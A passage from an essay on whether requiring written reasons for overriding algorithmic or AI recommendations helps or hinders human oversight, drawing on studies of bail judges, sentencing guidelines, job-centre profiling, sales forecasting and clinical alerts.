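Tetlock's model predicts that an overseer will shift towards what she thinks her manager wants. If this is why overseers defer to the AI, even a very short form could discourage overrides. Overrides should become more common again if the manager convinces staff that disagreement is welcome, even if the form stays the same.

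Fear of blame can make overseers either more or less likely to defer to the AI, depending on which mistakes come to light. An overseer will hesitate to stop a payment if the supplier would complain to her boss about a wrongful delay. But if fraud always makes the news and delays never do, the same fear will make her stop more payments.

A small model shows how effort and blame combine. Suppose the overseer thinks a proposal has a probability p of being wrong. Let A be the blame she expects for approving a wrong proposal, V the blame for overriding a right one, and e the effort of writing a reason, measured in the same units. If she cares only about protecting herself, she overrides when

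pA > (1 − p)V + e,

which means when p is greater than (V + e)/(A + V).

Suppose both mistakes bring equal blame (A = V = 1) and the overseer doesn't have to write a reason. She then overrides any proposal that is more likely wrong than right, so her threshold is 50%. If writing a reason burdens her as much as 0.2 units of blame, the threshold rises to 60%. If she can also halve the blame for a bad approval by saying "the agent recommended it", the threshold rises to 80%.

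The company would want a far lower threshold. At the earlier costs of £500 for a bad payment and £50 for a needless delay, it gains from rejecting any payment with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong (50 divided by 550). The overseer would approve payments she thought were probably fraudulent, because doing so would serve her own interests. Few real overseers are that selfish, but the model shows that the form and the excuse together could push an honest, competent person in that direction.

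### What Kentucky's judges had to explain

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant must put up money to get out of jail before trial. In Kentucky, an officer of the pretrial service describes the case to the judge by telephone, and the judge decides within minutes. From March 2011 the officers used a checklist of 12 questions, such as whether the defendant had missed a court date before. The defendant's total points determined whether their risk of missing court or being arrested again was rated low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, made release without having to put up money the default for defendants at low or moderate risk.

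*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, in the Kentucky Law Journal, describes judges as having to give a reason for not following the tool, but the duty to give written reasons was narrower. *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, required judges to write down their reasons for refusing a different benefit, a credit of $100 towards bail for each day a defendant spent in jail. It did not require written reasons when a judge departed from the default for low and moderate risk. Another section (2011) required a written order with reasons, but only for refusing release in certain drug cases where a conviction could lead to probation.

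In most cases, then, judges were required to give a spoken reason. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk".

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The checklist stayed the same throughout, and high-risk defendants never got a recommendation, so they could serve as a comparison group. After the law took effect, decisions to release defendants without requiring money rose by about 50% among those at low and moderate risk. Part of that rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to hear them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

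Most judges already knew the risk levels, so adding a recommendation should have changed nothing if it only conveyed information. Yet Albright found that lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can say she followed the legislature's recommendation.

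That explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate the effect of blame from other causes. The law also told judges what the legislature expected and made setting money bail slightly more work than not setting it, both of which would have increased lenient decisions. The study does establish that judges changed their decisions for reasons other than better information about the defendant.

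### Two-thirds of the time, they overrode it anyway

Someone who read only about that increase might conclude that Kentucky's judges had become deferential. They hadn't. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the default about two-thirds of the time. Had judges always followed it, the share of these defendants who got out before trial would have risen by 37 points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. (More people got out than received lenient bail, because some paid.)

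The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of that initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. It also points out that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

All three causes should have been weak in Kentucky. Saying "flight risk" takes about a second. The legislature's expectation was clear, but judges are elected and don't report to the legislature. And a judge who sets money bail has little to fear from being wrong. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that a mistake becomes visible only when the judge is lenient and something bad happens. A defendant who stays in jail can't show that he would have behaved well outside. In the model's terms, V is close to zero and A is large, so a judge who wants to protect herself will override the default on quite weak evidence. Lenient decisions rose because the law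 gave judges an excuse, which reduced A somewhat, but A didn't fall enough to make leniency the safer choice.

Judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from recommendations about as often. A federal judge found that they departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk*. The appeals court in that case declined to require a written reason for each bail decision because the county would have had to produce about 50,000 a year. The Kentucky and Harris County figures measure slightly different things, but they don't suggest that spoken reasons deterred Kentucky judges from departing from recommendations.

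Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but their departures still differed by race. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that white defendants gained more from the recommendation. Their chance of lenient bail rose by 17.5 points, compared with 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely to receive it. The gap would have been 3.3 points if risk levels alone had decided who received lenient bail, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

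Albright's analysis suggests that most of the racial gap in the law's effect came from differences between judges. More than half of Kentucky's counties have very few Black defendants, and the judges who responded least to the recommendation worked in counties with more Black defendants. Once Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Albright suggests that judges in more mixed counties may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, interpreted an earlier study, from 2019, differently. She told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones.

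A phrase like "flight risk" would not have revealed this pattern. Each override came with a reason that sounded acceptable, and researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of cases. A 2015 bill in the Kentucky Legislature proposed that judges' written reasons for refusing release in the drug cases be "specific to the defendant", which suggests that somebody found the existing reasons too general.

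### Virginia's written explanations

Since 1995, Virginia judges sentencing people for serious crimes have had to consider a recommended range, which a probation officer or prosecutor calculates on a worksheet from the offence and the criminal record. Judges may go above or below the range, but must then file a written explanation. An inadequate explanation isn't grounds for appeal. For most of the past two decades, judges have stayed within the range in roughly four cases out of five.

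The guidelines would have produced a lot of agreement even without the written explanations, so the explanations can't account for all of that figure. The state's sentencing commission based the ranges largely on the sentences judges were already giving. It also reads the explanations and proposes changes where judges keep departing for the same reason, so the recommendations move towards the judges as well as the other way round.

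Virginia's guidelines for people who violate probation are a better example. Judges are also supposed to explain in writing when they depart from these. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *VCSC Newsletter Spring 2022* (2022), judges followed them only 55% of the time from fiscal 2014 to 2020. The rate rose in the first half of fiscal 2022, after the commission revised them. Although the duty to write was much the same, the same judges departed from these guidelines more than twice as often as from the ones discussed above, apparently because they thought the recommendations were worse.

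Judges also respond to recommendations they can reject without explaining why. Some Virginia sentencing worksheets include a score for the risk that the offender will commit another crime, and for certain drug and property offenders a low score leads to a recommendation for something other than prison. A judge who chooses prison within the usual range still counts as following the guidelines, so she doesn't have to give a reason. Judges often chose prison anyway, but *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores still led them to give longer sentences to people who scored high and shorter ones to people who scored low.

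Mistakes in the worksheets offer a way to find out how much of this is deference in the bad sense, where judges follow the recommendation even when it is wrong. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) counts errors or omissions that affected the recommendation in 1,350 of 19,798 worksheets, or about 7%. In a 2012 study of similar mistakes in Maryland, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl found that judges gave longer sentences when an arithmetical error had made the recommendation too high, and shorter ones when an error had made it too low. The errors didn't change the facts of the case, so some of the judges' agreement with the guidelines must have come from following the recommendation itself.

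### Job centres and police stations

Overrides were far rarer in Poland's job centres. From 2014, a computer system sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, were ineligible for most training and job subsidies. Staff could change a profile but had to enter a justification, and they did so in 0.58% of cases.

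Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation, investigated why the figure was so low. It found that staff lacked time to think about individual cases, feared repercussions from their supervisors and assumed the computer was objective. The lack of time fits the effort explanation, and the fear of repercussions fits the blame explanation. But staff who believe the computer is objective will rarely override it, even if they don't have to give a reason.

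The official figure also missed some of the disagreement. The sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska, who studied how staff used the system, described informal workarounds. Staff who disagreed with a profile could adjust the answers until the computer produced the one they wanted. They didn't have to justify this, and the record showed them agreeing with the computer. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis.

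Austria planned something similar. Its employment service built a model that estimated each job seeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into high, medium and low groups, with most of the expensive support going to the middle group. Advisers would have the final say but would have to give reasons for changing a classification. Doris Allhutter and colleagues argued in 2020 that this safeguard was weak, because advisers with only a few minutes for each client would tend to accept the model's classification. The data protection authority stopped the system that year, before its general introduction, and the courts then spent years on the case, so there is no override rate from ordinary use to check that prediction against.

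Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess how likely a woman who reports violence by a partner is to be attacked again. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's rating in about 95% of cases. This high rate of agreement is partly due to the software, which lets officers raise a rating but not lower it. A requirement to explain overrides therefore doesn't apply when an officer thinks a rating is too high.

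RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and staff can change its estimate if they give a justification. Staff disagreed with RisCanvi in 3.2% of cases, according to 2021 press reports citing the Catalan justice department.

### A low override rate doesn't show that the rule caused it

None of these systems ran both with and without the reasons rule under otherwise similar conditions. Override rates range from 0.58% in Poland to about two-thirds in Kentucky, but the places also differ in how much time staff had, what they thought of the tool, who could punish them and which mistakes anyone would notice. A reasons rule may have contributed to the low Polish rate, but there is no way to tell from these rates whether it did.

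Part of the trouble is that an override rate combines how often people disagree with how often they act on it. Let u be the share of proposals that an overseer would reject if left to herself, and let J be the probability that she goes along with the agent anyway. The override rate is then

u(1 − J).

The official override rate of 0.58% doesn't show how often Polish staff deferred to the computer against their own judgment. If they privately disagreed with 10% of the profiles, they must have suppressed 94% of their objections, which would be a serious problem with deference. If they disagreed with only 1%, they suppressed 42% of their objections but mostly trusted the profiles.

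J can also change even if the rule doesn't. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models three ways this might happen. A judge may follow a tool more often if she sees its recommendations in most of her cases instead of a few. She may follow it less often if it labels so many people high-risk that she can't respond to all of them, or if she sees it make mistakes. These are models, not findings, although the paper uses data from a trial in Wisconsin to simulate how much the effects could matter. If overrides fell in the months after a company introduced both an agent and a reasons rule, growing familiarity with the agent could explain the drop.

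The final decision-maker may receive a recommendation that another person has already changed. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States and found that pretrial officers, like judges, can override the tool. A judge who follows a recommendation that an officer has changed is deferring to the officer rather than to the tool.

### Who gets the blame when an override goes wrong?

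Real cases suggest that people who depart from a tool's advice have reason to fear criticism. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. Critics complained that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Albright also quotes a school therapist who imagined someone asking, after a high-risk warning, "you're just going to let them go?"

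In 2002, D. Jordan Lowe, Philip Reckers and Stacey Whitecotton published an experiment on how mock jurors judge auditors, who check companies' accounts and get sued when they miss something. The jurors read about an auditor who had used a computerised decision aid and reached the wrong conclusion. If the aid was highly reliable, they held the auditor less responsible when she had followed it and more responsible when she had overridden it. This pattern would make an overseer who wants to avoid blame defer to the AI, and it should get stronger as AI agents improve.

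In a larger experiment, published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, with serious harm to the patient. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read that an AI had also missed the problem, or that an AI had found it. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care.

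| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were about 14 to 17 points more likely to blame a radiologist who mistakenly overrode a correct AI than one who made the error without AI. They were only slightly less likely to blame a radiologist who approved a mistaken AI finding, and that difference could be due to chance. Lowe and colleagues found that AI both raised blame for mistaken overrides and lowered it for mistaken approvals, perhaps because their jurors knew that the aid was highly reliable. Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI raised false alarms, which seemed to make them more forgiving of a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

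This applies less clearly to the payment agent. The radiologist ignored an alarm, and a patient suffered because nobody acted. An overseer who overrides the payment agent usually stops a payment that the agent has not flagged, and if she is wrong, a supplier waits a few days for its money. Jurors or managers might forgive too much caution more easily than a missed warning. The closer parallel to the radiologist is an overseer who approves a payment that the agent has flagged as suspicious, and a one-sided reasons rule might not cover her decision.

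People also judge a decision by standards other than the AI's advice. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had advised the standard treatment, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had advised an unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment had no similar advantage. So an overseer who overrides the agent can't assume that following established practice will fully protect her.

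Deferring to the AI also carries risks. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of risk scores, points out that a score can misrepresent a defendant's risk and so undermine the standing of officials who rely on it. If the public distrusts a tool, officials may struggle to defend a decision by saying they followed its score.

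### Can a written reason protect the person who overrides?

The usual reply is that requiring reasons should make overseers more willing to override the AI, because a note written at the time shows what the overseer knew before anyone could judge her with hindsight. "Bank details differ from the contract, supplier not answering the phone" is a good defence of an override even if the details turn out to be right. Doctors and auditors hear similar advice about keeping notes throughout their training.

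In the model, the rule can make an overseer override more often. Suppose again that each mistake brings one unit of blame and that writing a note is as unwelcome as 0.2 units. If a good note reduces the blame for a needless override from 1 to 0.4, she will override when she thinks the chance that the AI is wrong is above 0.6/1.4, or 43%. Without the rule, her threshold would be 50%. Kentucky may have been an extreme case of this, because a judge could depart from the recommendation by saying "flight risk" and hear no more about it.

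I know of no experiment that has tested this directly, by showing jurors or managers the same failed override with and without a written reason.

The most closely related evidence is mixed. In a later study by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Roughly three-quarters sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, but only about half did if he had also read it beforehand. Evidence that he had formed his own view seems to have protected him, although the jurors learned about his procedure, not his reasons.

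However, Andrew Reffett found in a 2010 experiment that people were more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had identified that kind of fraud as a risk and investigated it than if the auditors had never thought of it. The investigation made it easier to imagine how the auditors could have caught the fraud. A careful note can expose an overseer to blame in the same way. If she writes "new bank details, but the supplier confirmed them by email" and approves the payment, and the email turns out to be fake, her note proves that she noticed the warning sign, so she may look guiltier than a colleague who noticed nothing or wrote nothing down.

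Whether a note protects the overseer therefore depends on who reads it and when. A manager who reads a sample of notes every week, including those on decisions that turned out well, can see that an override was reasonable before its result is known. If people read the notes only after something goes wrong, her safest note is one that commits her to as little as possible.

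## Are the overrides that people make any good?

Whether a rule that discourages overrides helps or harms depends on which overrides it removes. By the earlier formula, if missed errors and needless overrides cost the same, removing overrides at random saves money whenever most of them are wrong. At the payment agent's costs, it saves money only if fewer than about 9% of them are correct. In the invented example, 8% of all proposals were wrong, so an overseer who rejected payments at random would be right 8% of the time, and her overrides would cost slightly more than they saved. If she did only a little better than chance, the company would want to keep her overrides, even though about nine in ten of them were needless.

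Most research on overrides weights all mistakes equally. A finding that overrides lower accuracy is therefore a good reason to discourage them where the two mistakes do about equal harm, but a weak one in the accounts department, where the harms differ.

### The outcome nobody sees

To judge whether an override was right, an organisation has to know what would have happened without it. A company that pays a fraudulent invoice eventually finds out. If the overseer stops the payment, the company may never learn whether the invoice was genuine. A complaint about the delay doesn't settle the question, because an honest supplier will complain but a fraudster may too.

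This is a selection problem because the people under study decide which outcomes get recorded. Bail is the standard example, since courts see how defendants behave only if a judge releases them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much the missing outcomes matter by assuming first that every jailed defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

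Sales forecasting mostly avoids this problem, because the company learns the actual sales whichever forecast it used. In other fields, researchers have needed some luck or an unusually cooperative employer to get around it.

### Bail judges against an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the eastern United States between 2016 and 2020. A simple algorithm assigned points for factors like age, criminal record and current charges, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

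Angelova and colleagues addressed the selection problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges more or less at random among people arrested at about the same time. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the behaviour of those defendants shows how similar people jailed by stricter judges would probably have behaved. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at many risk-score cut-offs to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release.

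For each judge they then calculated

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm),

where both terms are misconduct rates among released defendants, at that judge's own release rate. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order scores zero. A positive score means that her disagreements with the ranking made things worse. Like d′, the measure separates how well someone tells cases apart from how readily she intervenes.

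For about 90% of the judges, misconduct among the people they released was higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same rate. Across all judges, it was 2.4 percentage points higher on average. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, although that estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The overall figures show how judges could do worse than chance. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if released, a lower rate than among those the judges did release. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point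 in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Neither how often a judge overrode the algorithm nor her years of experience predicted how good her overrides were. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Performance in a judge's earlier cases did predict performance in her later ones (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so the differences between judges weren't just luck. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to rate most judges individually, so a company with a few dozen overrides per overseer is very unlikely to be able to rate its overseers this way.

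The study assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. The results barely changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime or weighted offences by harm. It is less clear how far the results apply elsewhere, because these judges had unusually little information. They generally decided from a short report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

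In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, even though most of the overrides were bad and pressure to follow the algorithm should therefore have helped. Perhaps the judges gave up good overrides along with the bad ones, or perhaps the period was too short for a small improvement to show.

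### Hiring, probation and a maths test

Hiring managers also seem to override too often. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations more often ended up with worse staff on average. Some of these apparent overrides may not have been overrides, because a manager may also hire a low scorer after a high scorer turns the job down. The result also concerns averages across managers, so some individual overrides may have been excellent.

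Federal probation officers in the United States can change the risk level that a scoring tool gives to a person under supervision. *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* found that these changes did not make predictions more accurate. But officers don't always make them for that purpose. According to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, official policy allows overrides for certain groups, including sex offenders and people with mental health issues. An officer may move a sex offender into a higher category to watch him closely because a new offence would be so serious, even if the officer accepts that he is unlikely to reoffend. The override then makes the risk level less accurate as a prediction, although the officer has not misjudged the risk.

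In an experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people predicted how others had done in a maths test, using a recommendation from either an algorithm or another person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Being able to override the algorithm therefore made people more willing to use it, which is a benefit in itself if the algorithm is good.

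In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants' adjustments lowered accuracy, although the loss after advice from the algorithm was too small to distinguish from chance. More worryingly, participants were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst ones, they changed them by less. An organisation that keeps an overseer for emergencies needs that person to intervene most when errors are large. However, the participants were students working from short personal profiles, with no records to consult or colleagues to ask.

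### Staff who caught the mistakes

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave each call a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. The highest-risk calls carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff could decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong information, such as zeros for families that had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. The fault gave them a rare natural experiment, because no researcher could ethically have planted such errors in real child-abuse cases.

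Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those that a correct score would not have flagged. They were more likely to override a flag when it was wrong, even though they needed permission to override, but they still followed more than half of the wrong flags.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. When calls showed a middling score of 11 to 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated about the same share of the calls that should have carried the flag whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigations largely supported these decisions. Over half of the underrated families in the middling group later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

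Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and the need for approval can't easily explain this. They could ignore scores below the flag without approval, yet even there they showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high. Perhaps staff notice a worrying fact in a file more easily than the absence of one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught these errors because they could still open the family's records, which held the correct information. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so later recruits might do less well. The study compares staff decisions with the tool's corrected score, so it shows that staff could make up for bad data, but not that they predicted harm better than the tool would have if it had worked properly. For the payment agent, the nearest equivalent is an overseer who notices that the agent has misread an account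 number. The bail judges had a harder task, because they had to predict better than an algorithm that was working as intended.

### Merchants who knew the suppliers

An American car-parts retailer ran an experiment to measure the value of its staff's overrides. It had built a tool that picked slow-selling products to remove from its shops, and its merchants, the staff who decide what the shops stock, rejected more than half of the tool's choices. The company honoured these overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, chosen at random. It could then compare the results of both decisions for the same products, when normally it would have seen the result of only one.

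In Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), honouring merchants' overrides cut profits by 5.77%. For parts new to the market, the overrides raised profits, by more than 23% according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of parts were not new.

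A new part has no sales history, so the tool had little to base a forecast on, but the merchants could ask the manufacturers' staff which parts were wearing out. The staff know this early because car owners usually get parts from a dealer while the car is under warranty, and the dealer buys them from the manufacturer. The same manufacturers supply the retailer, and merchants told the researchers in interviews that they had such conversations all the time. For parts that had been on sale for years, the tool already had the evidence, and the merchants' opinions mostly made its decisions worse.

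### Forecasters who couldn't leave the numbers alone

Company forecasts show a similar mixture on a larger scale. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. A program produced the forecasts, and staff changed 75% of them on average.

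Outside the retailer, the changes reduced the average error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Cutting a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it. In more than a third of the increases, staff raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if these three companies had banned increases but allowed cuts, the average error would have fallen by over 20 points.

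They think size matters because a forecaster who makes a large change will have to answer for it if it goes wrong, so she tends to wait until she has good information. Forecasters often made small changes just to show that they were doing their jobs. Requiring written reasons should discourage these small changes, which may be why it improved forecasts in Goodwin's experiment. But an overseer who approves or rejects a payment can't make a small override. A rejection based on vague unease stops the payment just as completely as one based on a phone call to the supplier.

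Fildes and Goodwin suggest that increases did badly because people are optimistic and sales staff are enthusiastic. But *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) reports a later laboratory experiment in which people who adjusted forecasts for a coming promotion consistently underestimated its effect. The optimism may therefore come more from the sales department than from human nature. The paper also describes an earlier study of a household-goods manufacturer where large adjustments for promotions badly damaged the forecasts, so the size of an adjustment is not a dependable guide to its quality either.

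### Could a written reason tell a good override from a bad one?

The merchants' good overrides were based on information the tool lacked, and staff in Allegheny County could see records that the tool had misread. Requiring written reasons could in principle reveal such information. A reviewer can check a reason like "The manufacturer says dealers are reordering this part", but not "I think this will sell".

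There is some evidence that better and worse decision-makers have different reasons for their decisions. Angelova and colleagues found that more and less accurate bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information it had in much the same way, but differed in how they used information it didn't have. Asked how they decide whether to set money bail, the less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges stressed mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

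Those were answers to a survey, however. A judge who relies on race is unlikely to write that on a court form, and she may not know what is influencing her. The researchers looked at judges' next four shifts after a case in which a defendant already on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide. The less accurate judges' release rate for other defendants, who had no connection to the crime, fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the more accurate judges' rate barely changed. A judge shaken by the earlier case would probably give "danger to the public" as her reason and believe it.

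Other bad reasons for keeping someone in jail would seem sensible to most reviewers. For example, the less accurate judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, but neither fact helps much in predicting whether someone will misbehave. Finding that out requires comparing the reasons with outcomes in many cases.

Forecasters can also explain almost any change in sales. Fildes and Goodwin heard staff attribute a rise in sales to customers stocking up before a price increase. Staff said customers had not done so the year before, when they also expected an increase, because interest rates had been high. Both explanations may be true, but people who can explain every random movement in a graph will always have a reason to change a forecast. A longer list of reasons is not necessarily better either. In the 2015 experiment, people responded to the amount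 of information they received and to details of little relevance, such as how recently the last promotion had taken place.

A written reason can be more useful for showing what the person was trying to do. At the retailer in the 2007 study, increases by staff appeared to make the forecasts much worse, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But the staff were estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, which is a higher number than likely sales. A note such as "added 50 so we don't run out" would have made this clear. A written reason would also help to distinguish a probation officer who doubts a risk score from one who accepts it but has another reason for close supervision.

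Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reason for every change and reviewing it when a large error occurs. In their survey, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

### Do people still improve on newer systems?

Better machines leave people fewer errors to catch, and the machines in the earlier studies were simple. The bail algorithm was a points system, and forecasting programs of the 2000s often just extended a trend. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the machine rose from 90% to 95%. In the 2026 experiment with used cars, even the group with the richest explanations was less accurate than the AI alone.

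Recent work on forecasting is only slightly more favourable to people. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's changes typically helped for just over half of the products. Cuts again did better than increases. People are usually allowed to intervene because they may have information the program lacks, but there was little evidence that forecasters used such information well. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for their usual bias did improve them, so the human contribution had some value. Because the paper reanalyses earlier data, it offers little evidence of how people would do against the newest systems.

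The clearest recent success comes from another experiment with car-parts merchants. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele, 2025), merchants could change the sales forecast that went into a stock-planning algorithm, and the algorithm worked out the rest. Profits were 4.92% higher than when the algorithm ran without their changes. New products can't account for much of that gain, since the paper's web appendix lists only 521 of them among 17,476 products.

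In the first experiment the merchants vetoed the tool's decisions, and in the second they corrected one of its inputs. Correcting an input may make better use of what they knew, because a merchant who has heard that demand is rising doesn't necessarily know how many parts each shop should hold. An overseer could do the same by telling the payment agent that a supplier has changed banks and letting it prepare the payment again. But the two experiments involved different tasks as well as different kinds of override, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the change of method. The merchants' advantage also depends on the algorithm not having the same information. If manufacturers sent the retailer their dealers' orders every night, a merchant's conversations with them would add much less.

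## Do written reasons turn into boilerplate?

Written reasons could pass on knowledge like the car-parts merchants', but only if people write down what they know. Researchers have read thousands of reasons that doctors, benefits judges and companies gave for departing from guidance, and many are boilerplate.

### What doctors type

The trials of accountable justification mainly counted prescriptions and tests. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examines what clinicians wrote in three pilot studies in Chicago. The record system prompted them to justify prescribing an opioid, giving an older patient a drug that is risky at that age, or ordering certain tests that older patients seldom need.

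Fifty clinicians wrote 560 reasons, averaging 28.7 characters each. Some named a diagnosis ("anxiety"), some gave a little context ("acute pain, short course"), and some mentioned a conversation with the patient, occasionally with just the word "discussed". The most common generic entry was a version of "benefits outweigh risk", which a doctor could write about any prescription they considered justified.

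Clinicians entered a reason in only 64% of encounters. In the rest, they left the box empty and let the system record that they had given no justification. They entered a reason for 76% of opioid alerts, 42% of alerts about risky drugs and 21% of alerts about tests.

Three physicians then rated whether each reason described an appropriate decision, and they couldn't tell for 65% of the reasons. However, they saw only the reasons, and a doctor who typed "anxiety" may have explained her decision at length elsewhere in the patient's record. The 65% therefore measures how often the reason alone was too little to judge the decision by, not how often the decision was bad.

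A short reason can still be a good one. "Account differs from contract" has 29 characters, about the Chicago average, and an auditor of the payment agent would know from it exactly what to check.

Clinicians explained far fewer of the tests than of the opioids, but the physicians rated a larger share of the reasons for tests appropriate. Perhaps the clinicians who explained a test were mostly those who had a good reason. If so, requiring an explanation would produce more reasons, but the extra ones would be worse.

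### Do reason codes match the chart?

Prescribing software also warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and often makes them pick a reason code to override the warning. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates at practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. They judged 338 appropriate, then searched those patients' charts for evidence that the prescriber's reason was true.

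| Reason code | Overrides checked | Chart supported the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 36% |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 60% |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 81% |

The two promises were less reliable than the statement about the past. A doctor who picks "will monitor" may well intend to order the blood test, but the system lets her proceed at once and nobody checks later whether she did. Experience didn't seem to help. In the study, staff physicians failed to do what was needed after about half of their appropriate overrides, compared with a quarter for other prescribers. The sample somewhat overstates the problem because the researchers chose the people who overrode most.

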